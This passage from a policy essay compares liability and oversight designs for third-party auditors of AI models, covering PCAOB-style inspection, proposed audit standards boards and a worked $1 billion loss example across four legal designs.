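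Legislators should be especially careful about combining this protection with Ball's. If a certified provider were protected against claims over misuse, and its auditor had followed best practice, the victims could sue only the criminal, who probably couldn't pay.

### Inspecting the auditors

Inspectors can find a bad audit before anyone is hurt, while lawsuits punish it only afterwards. The best-known example of such oversight is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. It sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States, inspects their work and can fine them or bar them from auditing. It carries out yearly inspections of firms with more than 100 listed clients and inspects most others at least once every three years.

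Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI. The government would approve its standards, but the non-profit could pay higher salaries than a government agency, which would help it hire specialists. It would accredit auditors, revoke accreditation and fine serious offenders. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to keep those industries from controlling it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent reviews of audit quality until such a body exists.

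Inspection can influence a small auditor with far smaller penalties than liability requires. Liability alone makes the $2 million test worthwhile only for an auditor with about $133 million at stake. If an inspector reviewed one audit in five and always noticed a missing test, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough to make the test worthwhile, provided it applied whether or not the model turned out to be flawed. Many audit firms could pay that much, and losing accreditation could cost them more.

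The evidence from accounting is fairly encouraging. Lamoreaux (2016) studied the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of which worked in countries that kept PCAOB inspectors out. The auditors that the PCAOB could inspect gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 reforms. Those that left tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a going-concern warning from the next auditor.

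These are indirect signs of better audits, and inspection has not made bad audits rare. In 2023 the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it reviewed, although it deliberately chooses many of the riskier ones. Losing auditors would also do more harm in AI, but the field is small enough to allow more thorough inspection. If ten frontier developers each had one audit a year, an inspector could repeat part of every audit instead of relying on a sample.

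An inspector also needs to know what a good audit looks like. Manheim and colleagues propose an AI audit standards board to keep guidance on this up to date as models change. They prefer broad principles to fixed limits, because a company told to keep a risk score below a set number will aim for just under it. They want auditors to report a serious fault even if the company fixes it during the audit. Otherwise a developer could submit an unsafe model, repair whatever the auditor found and receive a clean report. They also want confidentiality agreements to be public, so that readers know what an auditor can't tell them.

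Manheim and colleagues leave the board's funding and structure to a coalition of companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies, which would also decide whether the board accredits auditors. If the board only published standards, inspectors and courts could apply them, but the board couldn't catch an auditor that ignored them. Manheim and colleagues also think industry-led standards lack credibility, which is in some tension with giving companies a say in designing the board. Brundage and colleagues' rule about outside board members would help with this.

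The overseer can fail too. In an opinion on the German reform, the University of Cologne (2021) suggested considering liability for BaFin, the country's financial regulator, when it grossly neglects its duty to check company accounts. The university argued that liability would encourage careful work and compensate losses, just as it does for auditors. Large damages could cause the same problems for a small new AI overseer as for a small auditor, so it would be safer to start by having the overseer publish its inspection results and let outsiders review its methods.

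### Four designs and the same $1 billion loss

In the earlier example of a $1 billion loss, the provider is 90% at fault and the auditor 10%. The auditor has $300 million, and the criminal who misused the model has nothing. In the capped design, the auditor owes at most $150 million and is insured for all of it. In the safe-harbour design, the provider is certified and was merely negligent, the full protection applies, and the victims have no successful claim against the certifier. The table leaves out legal costs.

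| Design | If the provider can pay its share | If the provider has only $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped joint liability | Victims get $1 billion: $900 million from the provider, $100 million from the auditor | Victims get $600 million: $300 million from each |
| Capped joint liability with compulsory insurance | Victims get $1 billion: $900 million from the provider, $100 million from the auditor's insurer | Victims get $450 million: $300 million from the provider, $150 million from the insurer |
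| Proportionate liability with an oversight body | Victims get $1 billion: $900 million from the provider, $100 million from the auditor | Victims get $400 million: $300 million from the provider, $100 million from the auditor |
| Certification with a safe harbour | Victims get nothing | Victims get nothing |

When the provider can't pay, uncapped liability gives victims the most only because this auditor is rich. For small auditors, compulsory insurance is worth more to victims than unlimited liability. If the auditor had $50 million, victims would get $350 million under uncapped liability but still $450 million under the capped design, because the insurer would pay.

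The last row would change under Ball's weaker version. If the law set a threshold for injuries as well as for property damage, a loss this large would probably exceed it. The victims could then sue the provider, though they might have to overcome a presumption that it had been careful.

The designs also differ in who would pay for the $2 million test. Assume again that running it counts as reasonable care. Under uncapped joint liability, an auditor expects the test to save it $1.5 million if the provider can pay and $4.5 million if it can't, so it tests only when it expects the provider to go bankrupt. With a cap and insurance, the expected savings are $1.5 million and $2.25 million. The auditor still tests only when it expects the provider to go bankrupt, and then only if the insurer checks for the test and reduces the premium.

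Under proportionate liability, the saving is $1.5 million in both cases, which isn't enough by itself to justify the test. But if oversight adds a one-in-five chance of inspection, any penalty above $2.5 million for skipping the test makes it worth buying for every client. This is the only one of the four designs in which the auditor's effort doesn't depend on guessing whether the provider will go bankrupt. It works only if inspectors can recognise a missing test.

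Under a safe harbour, the testing a provider does depends on the certifier's standard. A strict standard could produce more testing than any lawsuit would. But the provider would have little financial reason to exceed the standard, so if the standard fell behind the technology, the testing would too.

Each design would drive away different auditors. Uncapped liability would discourage careful firms with money to lose, especially from auditing small developers that might go bankrupt. Compulsory insurance would exclude any auditor that insurers couldn't assess, perhaps including new non-profits with unusual methods. An oversight body would probably remove some of the weakest firms, as happened in accounting, though the cost of inspections could deter good specialists. A safe harbour would deter few auditors, but strict ones could lose clients to faster and cheaper rivals, as Scholl predicts.

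Proportionate liability with oversight gives auditors the steadiest reason to test, but in this example it leaves victims $600 million short when the provider has only $300 million. Legislators could cover that shortfall without making the auditor pay for the provider's fault, by requiring the provider to insure itself for the other $600 million or set that money aside. A small developer might not find an insurer willing to sell it that much cover, and legislators would then have to decide whether to let it release the model.
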